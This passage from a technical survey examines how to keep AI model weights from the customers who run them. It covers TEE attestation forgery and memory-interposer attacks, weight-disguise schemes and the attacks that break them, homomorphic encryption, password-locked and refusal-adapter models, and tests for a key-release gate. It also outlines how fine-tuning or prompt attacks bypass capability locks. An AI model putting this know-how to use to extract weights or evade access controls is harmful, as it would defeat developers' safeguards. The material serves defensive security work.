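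Chuang and colleagues showed that the danger is practical. They extracted an Intel key from a machine whose security status was "UpToDate", the status that careful brokers require, and used it to sign reports for unprotected software. They then presented an NVIDIA attestation report from a different computer as their own, and ran a front end for a language model outside any TEE while it passed both checks. They didn't have to break the GPU, because the broker relies on measured software to confirm that the GPU belongs to the same machine, and the broker cannot trust that software once the processor's evidence has been forged.

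The same researchers attacked Secret, a blockchain network in which every participating server shares one master key. They extracted a key from the protected memory of one server, used it to obtain the master key, and could then read the whole network's confidential data. A developer who uses one master key for several models runs a similar risk. Giving each customer a separate key limits the damage from a stolen key to the models that customer has, but if every customer has the same model, one stolen key still exposes it.

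An account check makes a forged report less useful to a thief, who would also need a customer's login, but it doesn't hinder a dishonest customer, who already has one.

### What updates and revocation can repair

When the flaw is in firmware or in the processor's updatable instructions (its *microcode*), the manufacturer can release a fix and the broker can then refuse older versions. This works only if the old firmware can't pretend to be new. AMD prevents that with signing keys that depend on the firmware version. Each chip contains a secret root seed, and simplifying slightly, the seeds for successive versions follow the rule

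seed for version v = hash(seed for version v + 1)

Suppose a flaw in version 5 lets an attacker steal its seed. The attacker can hash that seed to get the seeds for versions 4, 3 and so on, but can't reverse the hash to get the seed for version 6. Once AMD releases version 6, a broker that requires it will reject anything the attacker signs.

The root seed is at the top of this chain, so anyone who has it can calculate the seed for every version. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted it from AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They used only software, but needed full control of the host and its stored firmware. Their attack starts with a flaw in code that AMD built permanently into the chip, so no update can remove the flaw from existing processors.

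AMD replied that it saw no need for action, because the attack depends on a vulnerability it had already disclosed. It is reasonable not to count the attack as a new vulnerability, but that doesn't help the owner of a broker. A forged report from a Milan chip can claim the newest firmware version, so the broker can't block it by raising the minimum version. A developer with valuable weights should probably refuse Milan processors unless it trusts whoever runs them.

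Updates also can't prevent interposer attacks. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it can't change the memory encryption in current processors with new microcode, and they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

A manufacturer can *revoke* the certificate for a stolen attestation key, after which brokers with current revocation data will reject it. But somebody first has to discover which key was stolen, and that may never happen if the thief uses it quietly, because the evidence looks normal. Revocation also can't take back a master key that the broker has already released.

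Even when a manufacturer can fix a flaw, customers may have to wait for the update. AMD's firmware fix for Mior is dated 12 August 2026, but when the attack became public in November, AMD still planned to wait until December to give the platform firmware to server makers, who supply the BIOS update to customers. During those weeks, a broker that required the update would have locked out honest hospitals that couldn't install it yet, while a broker that didn't require it would have accepted evidence that a host could forge. For a dangerous model, the developer should accept the lockout and warn customers that it may happen.

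### The dispute over physical attacks

Intel and AMD both say their TEEs are not designed to stop physical attacks. In its reply to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) explains that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and no protection against altered or replayed data. Intel did not plan to register the attacks as vulnerabilities, and noted that it had published these limits in 2021. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) applies the same position to DDR5 servers. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations, for the same reason.

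There is a good argument for this position. Stronger memory protection came with a 512-megabyte limit, about 270 times too small for a 140-gigabyte model. Large cloud companies also guard their buildings, so an administrator who can change a server's software remotely often can't physically reach the machine. In that setting, a TEE stops many potential thieves, even if it can't stop a technician with an interposer.

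Chuang and colleagues object that many organisations use TEEs precisely because they don't want to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks let any computer that passes attestation join, wherever it is. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that keeping the server in a data centre doesn't remove the risk. A rogue technician could install an interposer, someone could plant one during shipping, or the authorities could compel the operator to give them access.

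The vendors' position is much harder to defend when the server is in the customer's building. The customer controls the host's software and can open the case, so it meets every requirement for DDRop from the day the server arrives. NVIDIA's design is meant to stop the platform operator, in this case the customer, from reading the weights, but by excluding physical attacks it assumes that the same operator won't tamper with the memory modules.

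OPAQUE promotes its Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) for this situation. Siddique told Pogorelec that "WCM protects the model from the customer." But OPAQUE directs readers to the research on physical attacks and doesn't claim to have solved them. Siddique's statement is therefore true of a customer who uses ordinary administrative tools, but doubtful for one prepared to spend a few hundred dollars and hire a hardware specialist.

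Protected hardware can still be worthwhile on a customer's premises. On an ordinary server, one administrator can copy the weights without leaving their desk. With a TEE, up-to-date firmware and carefully reviewed software, the same person has to obtain unusual equipment, open the server and risk being noticed by colleagues. Many hospitals and banks would never do this to avoid a licence fee, and a company selling a diagnostic model may reasonably rely on that. But a virology module, for which even one leak would be unacceptable, should run only in a building controlled by the developer or by a third party it trusts.

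### Site security and location checks

Intel advises anyone who relies on a TEE to find out how well the site protects the machine. A developer needs to know who can enter the server room, whether one person can enter alone, and who notices if someone opens a case. An annual inspection would miss an attack that takes three minutes, so the site needs continuous measures such as locked cages, cameras and alarms on the server cases. Staff should also inspect new servers before use, because an interposer may already be inside.

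These measures help only if the attacker doesn't control them. A hospital that wants to steal a model can turn off its own cameras. The developer could instead rent a locked cage in a data centre near the hospital and keep the only key. The connection would still be fast, but the hospital would lose some of the privacy and independence that made it want its own server.

A second defence is to release keys only to specific processors that the developer knows are in secure places. If a broker accepts any up-to-date Intel server of a certain generation, a thief can pass the broker's check with an attestation key from one such server anywhere in the world. The thief's options are narrower if the broker accepts only, say, 40 listed processors in two guarded data centres, because the key must then come from one of those 40. Intel says that platform owners can show which machines they control by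 identifying their certificates during attestation. But if a listed processor belongs to a dishonest customer, the list does not protect the weights on it.

Location checks serve a similar purpose without requiring each developer to know every processor. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to show that a confidential virtual machine is running in a known data centre. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects began adopting location checks and processor lists after learning about TEE.fail. Their response shows that they took the threat seriously, but it doesn't test whether the checks work.

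Ordinary attestation does not establish where a machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on encrypted connections that include attestation. The researchers tested seven ways of tying attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented an attacker from diverting traffic meant for a legitimate server to a compromised one. The weakness affected real systems, including one that Meta uses for WhatsApp.

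The result matters because channel binding protects the master key only while the private transport key stays inside uncompromised hardware. If an attacker has compromised one machine that the broker accepts, the broker may send the master key to that machine instead of the intended one. To prevent this, the broker should select the expected machine before the request arrives, and check the machine's identity as well as its software.

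## Alternatives to decrypting the whole model into memory

Ordinary load-time decryption leaves the complete weights readable in memory after each successful authorisation check. Researchers have tried to make what remains in memory less useful to an attacker. Some schemes rearrange or rescale the weights using a secret, some disguise the weights before an ordinary GPU uses them, and some compute on weights that stay encrypted. A useful way to compare these schemes is by what someone could read in memory while an authorised user runs the model. Many of the published tests consider a weaker attacker, who has the file but no permission to use it.

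### Tiered Language Models

A *Tiered Language Model* is an openly published model whose weights have a second, secret arrangement. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues presented the idea in June 2026 in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*. The key to the secret arrangement is a list of swaps, each of which exchanges an attention head (one unit of a layer's attention mechanism) with a head in another layer, or a neuron with a neuron in another layer. Together the swaps move about 5% of the parameters without changing their values. Anyone can run the model as published, and someone with the key can apply the swaps to get a model with extra abilities.

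Swapping parts of an ordinary finished model ruins it, so the developer has to train both arrangements from the start:

1. **Joint pretraining.** The model trains on public data in both arrangements. The movable 5% of the weights learn only from the keyed arrangement's errors, while the other 95% learn equally from both. The public arrangement can't adjust the movable weights, so it learns to rely on the rest.
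2. **Private fine-tuning.** The developer freezes the 95% and trains the movable weights on private data, using the keyed arrangement. The aim is to minimise

error on the private data + β × change in the public arrangement's predictions

β sets the strength of the penalty that protects the public model during training. Without this penalty, private training could damage the public model, because the public and private models use the same movable weights in different positions.

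Training both the public and keyed arrangements at every step roughly doubles the compute needed for pretraining. Training the keyed one at every 20th step adds about 5% and works almost as well. The public model also learns slightly more slowly, and at 180 million parameters it needed about 6% more steps to match an ordinary model.

El Feghali and colleagues fine-tuned a 650-million-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of Spanish. The keyed arrangement learned Spanish and kept its English, while the public arrangement's Spanish didn't improve. They also trained this model to follow instructions. In a standard test scored by another language model, the keyed arrangement's win rate rose from about 50% to over 85%, while the public one's fell to about 15%. They trained the smaller, 180-million-parameter model on biographies of 400 invented people, each with an age, profession, hobby and salary.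 The keyed arrangement recalled all 400 biographies perfectly, and the public one recalled none.

They then attacked the smaller model by fine-tuning its public arrangement on half of the biographies, to see whether this would bring out the rest. The model memorised that half, but after 100 passes it still recalled none of the others. It also learned no faster than a model that had never seen any biographies, which suggests that the hidden facts gave the attacker no head start. But knowing one invented person's salary doesn't help predict another's, so this test doesn't show how hard it would be to retrain a skill. An attacker who wanted the Spanish could train the public model on Spanish text, and the test doesn't measure how much training that would take.

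When El Feghali and colleagues applied random portions of the key, with 100 trials for each size, recall stayed near zero until they used more than 90% of the swaps. An attacker who tests guesses by looking for biographies would therefore see almost no sign of progress. But the keyed arrangement is also good at ordinary English, so an attacker could instead check whether each swap improves the model's predictions of everyday text. El Feghali and colleagues say they did not cover structured searches for the permutation.

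Private training also leaves traces in the sizes of the weights. A simple detector that uses these sizes found the movable weights with an F1 score of about 54%, compared with about 10% for flagging every weight. F1 combines the share of flagged weights that are movable with the share of movable weights that are flagged. The detector therefore reveals a good deal about which weights move, but not where they go. El Feghali and colleagues offer no cryptographic proof that the permutation is hard to find.

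None of these attacks involves an authorised user. While an authorised user runs the model, the computer's memory contains all the weights in the keyed order. The user could compare that copy with the public file to find every swap, then share the key. For the 650-million-parameter model, the key takes up less than 13 kilobytes, small enough to paste into a message. A developer could have a broker release the key only to a TEE, but protecting the key from the user would then depend on the TEE.

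An encrypted GRAM module is also readable once decrypted in an authorised user's memory, but AES protects it until then. With a Tiered Language Model, everyone already has the private weights in readable form and lacks only their order. If someone finds a good way to search for that order, the developer can't withdraw the published file. The method's main advantage is convenience, since one model can serve everyone and a very small key unlocks the private part. It also supports several keys, which El Feghali and colleagues tested with German, Turkish and Spanish. However, each higher level includes all the lower ones, whereas GRAM's modules can be combined freely.

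### Locks that alter the weights

An older idea is to make the key part of every calculation. In 2020, Alam and Mukhopadhyay (2020), in *Deep-Lock*, proposed hiding each weight separately:

locked weight = S(weight ⊕ key for that weight)

The symbol ⊕ combines two values bit by bit, and S is a public substitution table borrowed from AES. A master key generates the separate keys. The user must supply it with every query, and the program reverses the formula to recover the weights. With a wrong key, the test models did no better than guessing. Fine-tuning them on 10% of the original training data didn't help, although the same amount had restored an earlier scheme's models to about 80% accuracy.

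Alam and Mukhopadhyay say that Deep-Lock never leaves the unlocked model in memory, but a user who watches the program run can still collect every weight, as with layer-by-layer decryption. The lock is also much weaker than full AES, which repeats such steps many times. Someone who knows one original weight can look up the locked value in the table and calculate that weight's key. In standard AES-128, 16 neighbouring key bytes reveal all the others, which would be a serious problem for a model fine-tuned from a public one. The largest model in the tests had 1.25 million parameters, so Deep-Lock is mainly of historical interest.

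LoREnc, the method that moves the four strongest patterns of each weight matrix into an add-on, avoids rebuilding the original matrix. Ahn and colleagues split the add-on again into an encrypted adapter and a *restoration key*, which the device keeps in a TEE. During each calculation the program adds three parts:

damaged weights + encrypted adapter + restoration key = original weights + ordinary adapter

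LoREnc increased the arithmetic for Stable Diffusion 1.5 by 0.4%. Running time on a phone rose by 0.2%, but this was measured only on the middle block of the image-generating network because the phone had too little memory to run more. LoREnc also resisted fine-tuning better than an earlier method, NNSplitter. After training on only 1,000 samples, the model locked with NNSplitter returned to its original score, while the one locked with LoREnc recovered only about a quarter of its lost score.

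Ahn and colleagues point out that even authorised users can't directly read the original weights, which matters if the developer wants to keep the base model separate from its adapters. But a user who can read all three parts can add them together to get a complete working model. LoREnc therefore protects the model from its user only if the restoration key stays in the TEE during the calculation as well as in storage. Ahn and colleagues exclude direct leaks of the key from their threat model.

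*A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) describes KeyObf, which works without special hardware and addresses the problem that a user can delete a permission check from a program. KeyObf multiplies the weights of some layers by a secret number and corrects the result later in the network. For example, if it multiplies a layer's weights by 0.2, the later correction must multiply by 5, which KeyObf splits into 0.25 × 20. The 0.25 goes into the published model, and the 20 goes into an encrypted credential that the developer issues to each user. A program that skips the check never gets the 20, so its answers are wrong.

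Song and colleagues confirmed this on six small image-recognition models. When they bypassed the check, the complete version gave invalid output, while a version that stored the whole correction in the model worked normally. With valid credentials, accuracy was almost unchanged, but average running time rose from 209 to 391 milliseconds. The developer can also add a user without changing the published model.

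The secret is easier to search for than an encryption key, because a nearly correct factor still works. In one test, the model kept at least 90% of its accuracy when all the factors were up to 4.8% too low or 3.2% too high. An attacker can therefore try some factors, measure the accuracy and adjust them. This doesn't work on a 256-bit AES key, because the output from a key with one wrong bit doesn't show that the other 255 are right. With 100 labelled images and at most 2,000 tries, Song and colleagues recovered a working model in all three trials when there were 10 factors, but in none when there were 88 or more.

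An authorised user doesn't need to search, because the program decrypts the factors into memory. Song and colleagues assume that authorised users won't share their keys. Even without the factors, a tool that monitors the running model extracted 48.9% of its weights, and adding the key to the calculation did not change that figure. KeyObf is therefore a better licence check than one a user can delete, but it does little to stop a paying customer from copying the model.

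### Disguised weights on an ordinary GPU

A phone or laptop may have a TEE, but it is usually too small and slow for a large model. *TransLinkGuard* cites an estimate that a language model runs about 50 times slower entirely inside a TEE. Protected data-centre GPUs avoid this problem, but consumer devices generally don't have them. One response is *split execution*, in which the TEE keeps a small secret while an ordinary GPU does most of the arithmetic on disguised weights. The user can read the disguised weights but should not be able to use them without the TEE.

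The simplest version places only some layers inside the TEE and leaves the rest readable, which gives an attacker most of the model to start from. *TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) instead disguises every layer by shuffling the rows of its weight matrices. Suppose a neuron has weights 2 and 5 and receives inputs 3 and 4. The correct result is 3 × 2 + 4 × 5 = 26. If the GPU has the weights in the order 5 and 2, the same inputs give 23. The TEE stores the order, so it can swap the inputs to 4 and 3, which gives 26 again.

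Between layers, the TEE puts the intermediate values in the order that the next layer needs. It also adds random numbers, called a *mask*, before the GPU does one of its calculations, and removes their effect afterwards. Without the mask, an observer could compare the values on each side of the TEE and work out the order. For LLaMA2-7B, this reordering took about 0.01% as much arithmetic as the model itself. Li and colleagues counted operations but did not measure running time, which also depends on the time taken to move data in and out of the TEE at every layer.

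Li and colleagues tested an attacker who copies the disguised weights and trains them on less than 1% of the original training data. On a reading-comprehension test, the attacker's copy of LLaMA2-7B scored 6.9%, compared with 4.5% when starting without any weights and 68.3% with the unprotected ones. They also note that a matrix with 4,096 rows has far too many possible orders to guess. As with SecNeuron's keys, though, this protects the weights only if the attacker has no better method than guessing.

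A better attack soon appeared for systems that reuse random vectors to make their masks. Removing a mask's effect requires multiplying the mask by the weight matrix, which the TEE is too slow to do for every calculation. A practical system may therefore prepare a limited set of random vectors and reuse them in different combinations. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes how an attacker can learn this set, cancel the masks and recover the secret orders one layer at a time, exposing all the weights without breaking the TEE. Using a fresh mask for every calculation would prevent the attack but would sacrifice much of the speed that justified the design.

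### Amulet

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, replace the shuffle with a more thorough disguise. The TEE decrypts the model after an attestation check, disguises it and places the disguised version in ordinary memory. If X is a layer's input and W its weights, the TEE chooses secret random matrices P, A and B, and the GPU computes

(P X A) × (A⁻¹ W B) = P (X W) B

A⁻¹ is the inverse of A, so the two cancel out. For example, using single numbers instead of matrices, suppose the weight is 3, the input is 4, and the secrets are P = 7, A = 2 and B = 5. The disguised weight is 3 × 5 ÷ 2 = 7.5 and the disguised input is 7 × 4 × 2 = 56. The GPU multiplies them and gets 420. The TEE divides by 7 × 5 and recovers 12, the product of the original weight and input.

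The disguised result of one layer can go straight into the next, whose weights have been prepared to accept it. Data therefore enters and leaves the TEE once per calculation instead of at every layer. *Activation functions*, such as the one that replaces negative numbers with zero, don't work on mixed-up values, so Amulet temporarily converts the mixture into a shuffled, enlarged matrix, applies the function to each value and restores the original disguise.

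Mao and colleagues tested Amulet on a laptop with image models and language models up to the largest version of GPT-2. It took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as running the unprotected model on the GPU, but was 8 to 9 times faster than running everything inside the TEE. The extra matrices also made the models larger, and the largest image model grew from 223 to 677 megabytes. The TEE returns only the model's final choice, without scores for the alternatives, so users get less information they could use to imitate the model.

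Amulet also needs new masks for each calculation. For the smallest GPT-2, the initial preparation took 4.5 seconds, and each later set of masks took 0.7 seconds. The device can do this preparation while idle. But a language model makes a separate pass for each token it generates, so if every pass needed a new set, a 500-token answer would require about six minutes of preparation. Mao and colleagues tested GPT-2 on sorting text into categories, which needs only one pass, so their timings don't show whether Amulet would be fast enough for a chatbot.

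They also present a proof that someone who sees the disguised weights and all the intermediate values learns nothing about any layer's original weights. The proof treats layers separately, and they argue that combining layers reveals nothing more. But their formulas for attention do reveal some information. They disguise two successive attention matrices, V and O, as N⁻¹VS and S⁻¹ON, where N and S are secret. Multiplying the two disguised matrices cancels S and gives N⁻¹(VO)N, which has the same *eigenvalues*, a set of numbers that characterise a matrix, as VO. An attacker could compare these eigenvalues with those of public models and probably tell which model the developer started from, although the eigenvalues don't reveal the weights themselves.

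Several attacks on disguised weights have relied on a public model. A fine-tuned model's weights are usually close to those of the model it came from, so an attacker can look for the transformation that best matches the disguised weights to the public ones. The ArrowMatch attack did this against shuffled and rescaled weights, and researchers then designed ArrowCloak to resist it. In August 2026, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* described a way to break ArrowCloak using only the public starting model, a description of the architecture and the disguised weights. The attacker didn't need to query the protected model or have any of its training data.

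A month later, Zhou and colleagues treated many of these disguises as one mathematical family and derived a systematic attack on it. They also proposed two more transformations that remove the patterns the attack uses. These may lead to better designs, but a developer shouldn't rely on a new disguise just because it resists the previous attack. A model trained from scratch, with no close public relative, would probably be harder to recover this way.

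Even a perfect disguise needs a secure TEE, because anyone who breaks into the TEE can take the secret matrices and undo the disguise. A disguise also doesn't prevent distillation. Mao and colleagues say they aim to give an attacker no more than they could get by querying the model. If a disguise achieved that, it would be a real improvement over an ordinary gate on a customer's laptop.

### Computing on encrypted weights

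*Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Decrypting the result gives the same answer, or nearly the same, as doing the arithmetic on the original numbers. A machine running the model this way would never hold readable weights, so reading its memory would reveal only ciphertext and the structure of the calculation.

The developer could use this as a gate by publishing the encrypted weights and keeping the decryption key. Cheng and colleagues describe such a scheme, in which the user runs the encrypted model and sends the encrypted answer to the developer, who decrypts it only if the user has permission. Without permission, the model is useless to the user, even on their own computer. But the developer has to decrypt every answer and can read them all, which a hospital might not accept.

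Speed is a bigger problem. *MOAI* (2026) lists GPU times for the operations needed to run Llama-3-8B on one encrypted token, and they add up to about 24 seconds per layer. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so one token takes about 13 minutes of GPU time. In the loading tests by Zhu and colleagues, an unencrypted model four times as large generated 43 tokens per second, or about 33,000 in 13 minutes. The hardware differed, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

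Even this speed depends on leaving the weights unencrypted. MOAI encrypts the user's text, to hide it from whoever runs the server, and multiplies it by unencrypted weights. Encrypting the weights instead would probably be slower. The first layer could multiply encrypted weights by unencrypted text, but its result would be encrypted, so later layers would have to multiply one ciphertext by another. *TurboFHE* (2026), a system that spreads computation on encrypted data over several GPUs, explains that each such multiplication also requires a *key switch*, an operation that uses large additional keys.

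Ciphertexts are also much larger than the data they encrypt. All these systems use CKKS, a form of homomorphic encryption for approximate arithmetic that packs many numbers into one ciphertext. *Cachemir* (2026), which generates text with GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3-8B, packs 32,768 numbers at a time. With its settings, a full-sized ciphertext takes about 29 megabytes, while the same numbers unencrypted take 66 kilobytes at 16 bits each. An 8-billion-parameter model encrypted this way would grow from 16 gigabytes to about 7 terabytes, although a real system could store some weights in smaller ciphertexts.

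A ciphertext can also go through only a limited number of multiplications in a row (13 with Cachemir's settings) before the program has to refresh it. Refreshing, or *bootstrapping*, is itself a calculation on encrypted data, and *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) notes that it is slow and adds a small error. Language models need it often because they have many layers, and because functions that are simple on ordinary numbers have to be approximated with additions and multiplications. In MOAI's figures, bootstrapping takes over three seconds per layer, compared with about 18 for the matrix multiplications.

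For language models, homomorphic encryption best limits what a user can read, but it is still far too slow to replace a load-time authorisation check. It may suit a small classifier whose users can wait for a result. Faster software and hardware could make it suitable for more models, but a system that hides only the prompt doesn't show that hiding the weights is practical.

### Locks on behaviour

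Some methods leave every weight readable and train the model to withhold an ability. A *password-locked model* behaves like a weaker model, or refuses, unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. The ability is still in the weights, and El Feghali and colleagues cite experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues in which fine-tuning on a few examples recovered it without the password. Anyone given the password can also pass it on.

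*Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan) removes the password and lets the service provider decide what each customer may use. It trains one refusal adapter for each feature, such as mathematics or writing database queries. If a customer hasn't paid for mathematics, the provider attaches that adapter to their session, and the model refuses mathematics questions. This is the reverse of an encrypted capability adapter, which adds an ability.

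Combining several refusal adapters at first made the models refuse everything, sometimes by repeating "Sorry". He, Duddu and Asokan fixed this by keeping the combined adapter's strength in each layer slightly below that of the strongest single adapter. Locked features then scored zero in the main tests, and performance on unlocked features fell by no more than 7%. Attaching an adapter took about one second per session.

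The provider's control of the model matters more than the refusal training. When the researchers attacked a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with prompts designed to bypass the lock, the best attack succeeded 95% of the time against a password-locked version and 5% of the time against Locket. But they assume that customers can only send prompts. Customers who had the files could run the base model without the adapter, so they wouldn't need an attack. If the model stays on the provider's server, customers can't read the weights, with or without Locket.

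### Comparing the guarantees

Cheng and colleagues compare several ways of distributing a model while keeping control over its use. They rate software obfuscation as low in overhead but weak against someone who can inspect the whole program. They rate TEEs as strong if the hardware is trustworthy, with moderate overhead. They consider homomorphic encryption strong even without trustworthy hardware, but 1,000 to 100,000 times slower than ordinary computation. A hybrid can protect a small essential part of the model in a TEE and obfuscate the rest, so its security depends on both methods. Split execution is a hybrid of this kind, while KeyObf and Deep-Lock are closer to obfuscation.

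Their comparison also includes a method that doesn't hide the weights. The developer trains the model to give secret answers to secret questions, called *fingerprints*, and then sends those questions to public services that may be running it without permission. If a service fails to report a share a of its queries, the chance that n secret questions expose it is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

For example, if a service hides 5% of its queries, asking 100 questions gives a 99.4% chance of catching it. Cheng and colleagues added about 1,000 fingerprints to a 7-billion-parameter model with almost no loss of accuracy. In their tests with up to 2,000 fingerprints, at least half survived ordinary fine-tuning. Fingerprints could help a company enforce a licence, but the company can't query a copy that a thief runs privately.

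In data centres, a protected GPU can now run the whole model without a disguise. Cheng and colleagues considered TEEs unsuitable for models with billions of parameters because suitable GPUs weren't commercially available at the time. A developer who can require protected GPUs should generally prefer them, despite the attacks on TEEs, because the disguises also need a TEE and add another way to fail. On phones and laptops, split execution may be the best available option, but its record doesn't justify using it for a capability that must never leak.

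| Scheme | Secret | What is readable while an authorised user runs it | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered Language Models | Order of about 5% of the weights | All weights, in the keyed order | About 5% more pretraining compute | Tests up to 650 million parameters, no proof |
| Deep-Lock | Master key | Each weight as the processor uses it | Unlocking for every query | Image models up to 1.25 million parameters |
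| LoREnc | Restoration key | Damaged weights and adapter, plus the key if it leaves the TEE | Under 1% | Fine-tuning recovered about three-quarters of an image model's lost score |
| KeyObf | Correction factors | Rescaled weights and the factors | 88% more running time | Small image models, a search found 10 factors but not 88 |
| TransLinkGuard | Row orders and masks | Shuffled weights | Under 0.1% extra arithmetic, delay not measured | Resisted retraining, but similar systems that reuse masks leak all weights |
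| Amulet | Random matrices | Disguised weights and intermediate values | 2.8 to 4.8 times the running time, up to triple the storage | Layer-by-layer proof, tests up to GPT-2 XL |
| Homomorphic encryption | Decryption key | Ciphertext and the model's structure | 1,000 to 100,000 times slower | Rests on well-studied mathematical problems |
| Password-locked models | Phrase in the prompt | All weights | Fine-tuning before release | A few training examples recover the ability |
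| Locket | None, the provider checks the account | Nothing on the provider's server, everything on the user's | About one second per session | At most 5% of prompt attacks succeeded |
| OML fingerprints | Secret questions and answers | All weights | Almost none while running | About 1,000 fingerprints in a 7-billion-parameter model |

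## Testing a gate before relying on it

A successful load is weak evidence that a gate is secure, because a gate that releases its key to every machine will also work for honest customers. It is more useful to test the gate with requests it should refuse. A failed test may expose whatever the gate is protecting, so it makes sense to use a harmless sample model and sample key, both of which are on NVIDIA's list of things to prepare.

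### Eight tests and their expected results

Testers should begin with a load that works. An approved server passes attestation, receives the sample key, decrypts the model and answers a question. Each test then changes one thing:

| Test | Change from the working load | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong measurement | One altered byte in the serving software | No key, and the refusal identifies the measurement |
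| Reused nonce | Evidence from an earlier successful request | No key, because the evidence is old |
| Relayed evidence | Genuine, fresh evidence sent with another machine's transport key | No key, because the evidence names a different transport key |
| Revoked firmware | Revocation data that covers the server's firmware | No key, and the refusal identifies the firmware or certificate |
| GPU outside confidential mode | Confidential mode switched off | The launch, attestation or key release fails |
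| Altered header | One changed character in the signed policy | The loader and the broker each reject the signature |
| Older file | A correctly signed earlier release | No key, because the release is too old |
| Lapsed renewal | No contact with the broker after loading | The server stops on time and erases its keys and weights |

A broken broker may appear to pass because it refuses every request. Testers should therefore count a refusal only if the stated reason matches the change they made. For example, if the relay test accidentally uses an old nonce, the broker will refuse because of the nonce, and the test won't show whether the broker checks the transport key. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* specifies which evidence to keep from each test, such as a refusal that names the changed measurement. Its tests cover altered software, the GPU's mode and expired manufacturer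 data, but not relayed evidence or an altered header, so developers who use NVIDIA's design need to add tests for those.

For the measurement test, NVIDIA also changes the virtual machine's firmware, kernel, disk image, and number and type of processors. If the server still gets the key after one of these changes, the broker is not checking all of the evidence.

The nonce test needs two requests. In the first, the tester asks for a new nonce but replies with old evidence, so the nonces don't match. In the second, the tester sends the old evidence with the old nonce. These match, so only a broker that tracks used nonces will reject the request.

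In a second version of the relay test, the tester forwards the approved server's evidence with that server's real transport key. The request is valid, so the broker should release the master key, but the relaying machine shouldn't be able to decrypt it.

Tests with revoked firmware are harder to arrange, since testers can't sign a revocation list as Intel or AMD. They can install outdated firmware on a spare server, or set up a test verifier that trusts their own certificates. They should also test the gate with access to the manufacturer's data blocked, because a badly written verifier could treat a missing revocation list as an empty one and accept every revoked machine. NVIDIA expects the gate to *fail closed*, which means it withholds the key when something goes wrong.

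Users can mark a GPU as ready by hand, so the GPU test should include a GPU that someone has marked ready without attestation. The broker should still refuse. NVIDIA says confidential mode blocks developer tools such as Nsight Systems, which measures how programs use the GPU. If Nsight Systems works, the GPU may be in the wrong mode.

If the loader rejects an altered header, the broker never receives it, so testers should also send the header straight to the broker, as a customer with a modified loader could. They should then check that the loader refuses an unencrypted model and a model signed with an unknown key.

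The older-file test should include restoring a backup of the broker to check that this doesn't bring back an old minimum release number. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* advises keeping the previous software measurements when the virtual machine's image changes, which helps if the new version fails. The developer should also store these old measurements outside the approved list and require a new approval before anyone uses them.

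To test renewal, testers cut the server's connection to the broker and record when the server gives its last answer. They repeat this with the virtual machine's clock set back, and again after pausing the machine past the expiry time. In a related NVIDIA test, the developer disables a key and the model fails to decrypt at startup. That test covers only future loads, so it doesn't replace testing a server that is already running.

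### Searching for readable weights

A gate can pass all eight tests while its serving program leaves readable weights on a disk. To find them, testers can put a marker in the sample model and search for it wherever data might leak. The marker can be eight random 16-bit weights, 16 bytes in total, placed in the row for a vocabulary token that the tests never use so that they don't affect the answers.

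There are over 10^38 possible markers, and a one-terabyte disk has about 10^12 places where a marker could start. The chance that the marker appears there by coincidence is therefore less than one in 10^26. Not finding it is weaker evidence, because the software may have compressed the weights or converted them to another number format. Testers should also search for converted versions of the marker and for the sample keys, and plant a copy of the marker to confirm that the search can find it.

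- **Logs.** Testers should send malformed requests to provoke error messages, then search the logs. The package described in NVIDIA's *FLARE Confidential Federated AI Deployment Guide* gives each confidential virtual machine an unencrypted log disk that people outside can open and inspect. This is useful for maintenance, but anything the program writes there has left the protected environment.
- **Crash dumps.** Testers should crash the program while it is loading the model and again while it is answering. They should check the network as well as the disk, because some software sends crash reports to its maker.
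- **Swap space.** Filling the machine's memory forces the operating system to move data to disk if swapping is on. The approved image should have it switched off.
- **Temporary files.** NVIDIA allows readable temporary files inside the virtual machine and removes them at shutdown. Testers should also cut the power, since clean-up code won't run then. NVIDIA's configuration for virtual machines puts temporary model files in a memory-backed folder, whose contents disappear when the memory does.

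Testers should run these searches both from the host and inside the virtual machine. From the host, they will see only ciphertext on an encrypted disk, even if the serving program has saved a complete readable model there. Searching inside the virtual machine requires a diagnostic image with a login, and the broker should give that image only sample keys. Testers should also try to attach a debugger and copy the virtual machine's memory from the host. These attempts should fail or produce ciphertext.

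### Retraining the model without its capability unit

If the developer encrypts only one capability unit, the tests so far don't show whether withholding it makes any difference. To find out, testers need to delete the unit from a copy of the model, fine-tune the rest on the missing subject, and measure how quickly the ability returns.

The developer should set the attacker's budget and the highest acceptable score before the test. O'Brien and colleagues' attack on a 6.9-billion-parameter model took 17 hours on two GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours. If the compute needed rises in proportion to the model's size, the same attack on a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 345 GPU-hours, or 43 hours on a server with eight similar GPUs. Any organisation able to run such a model could probably afford that, so a test with a smaller budget would be unconvincing.

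Testers should try several amounts of text and several training settings and keep the best result, as an attacker would. They should also put relevant documents in the prompt, and score the model on realistic tasks as well as text prediction. The complete model's score is the target. Comparing two smaller models, one of which never trained on the subject, can show how much of the recovery comes from knowledge left in the core.

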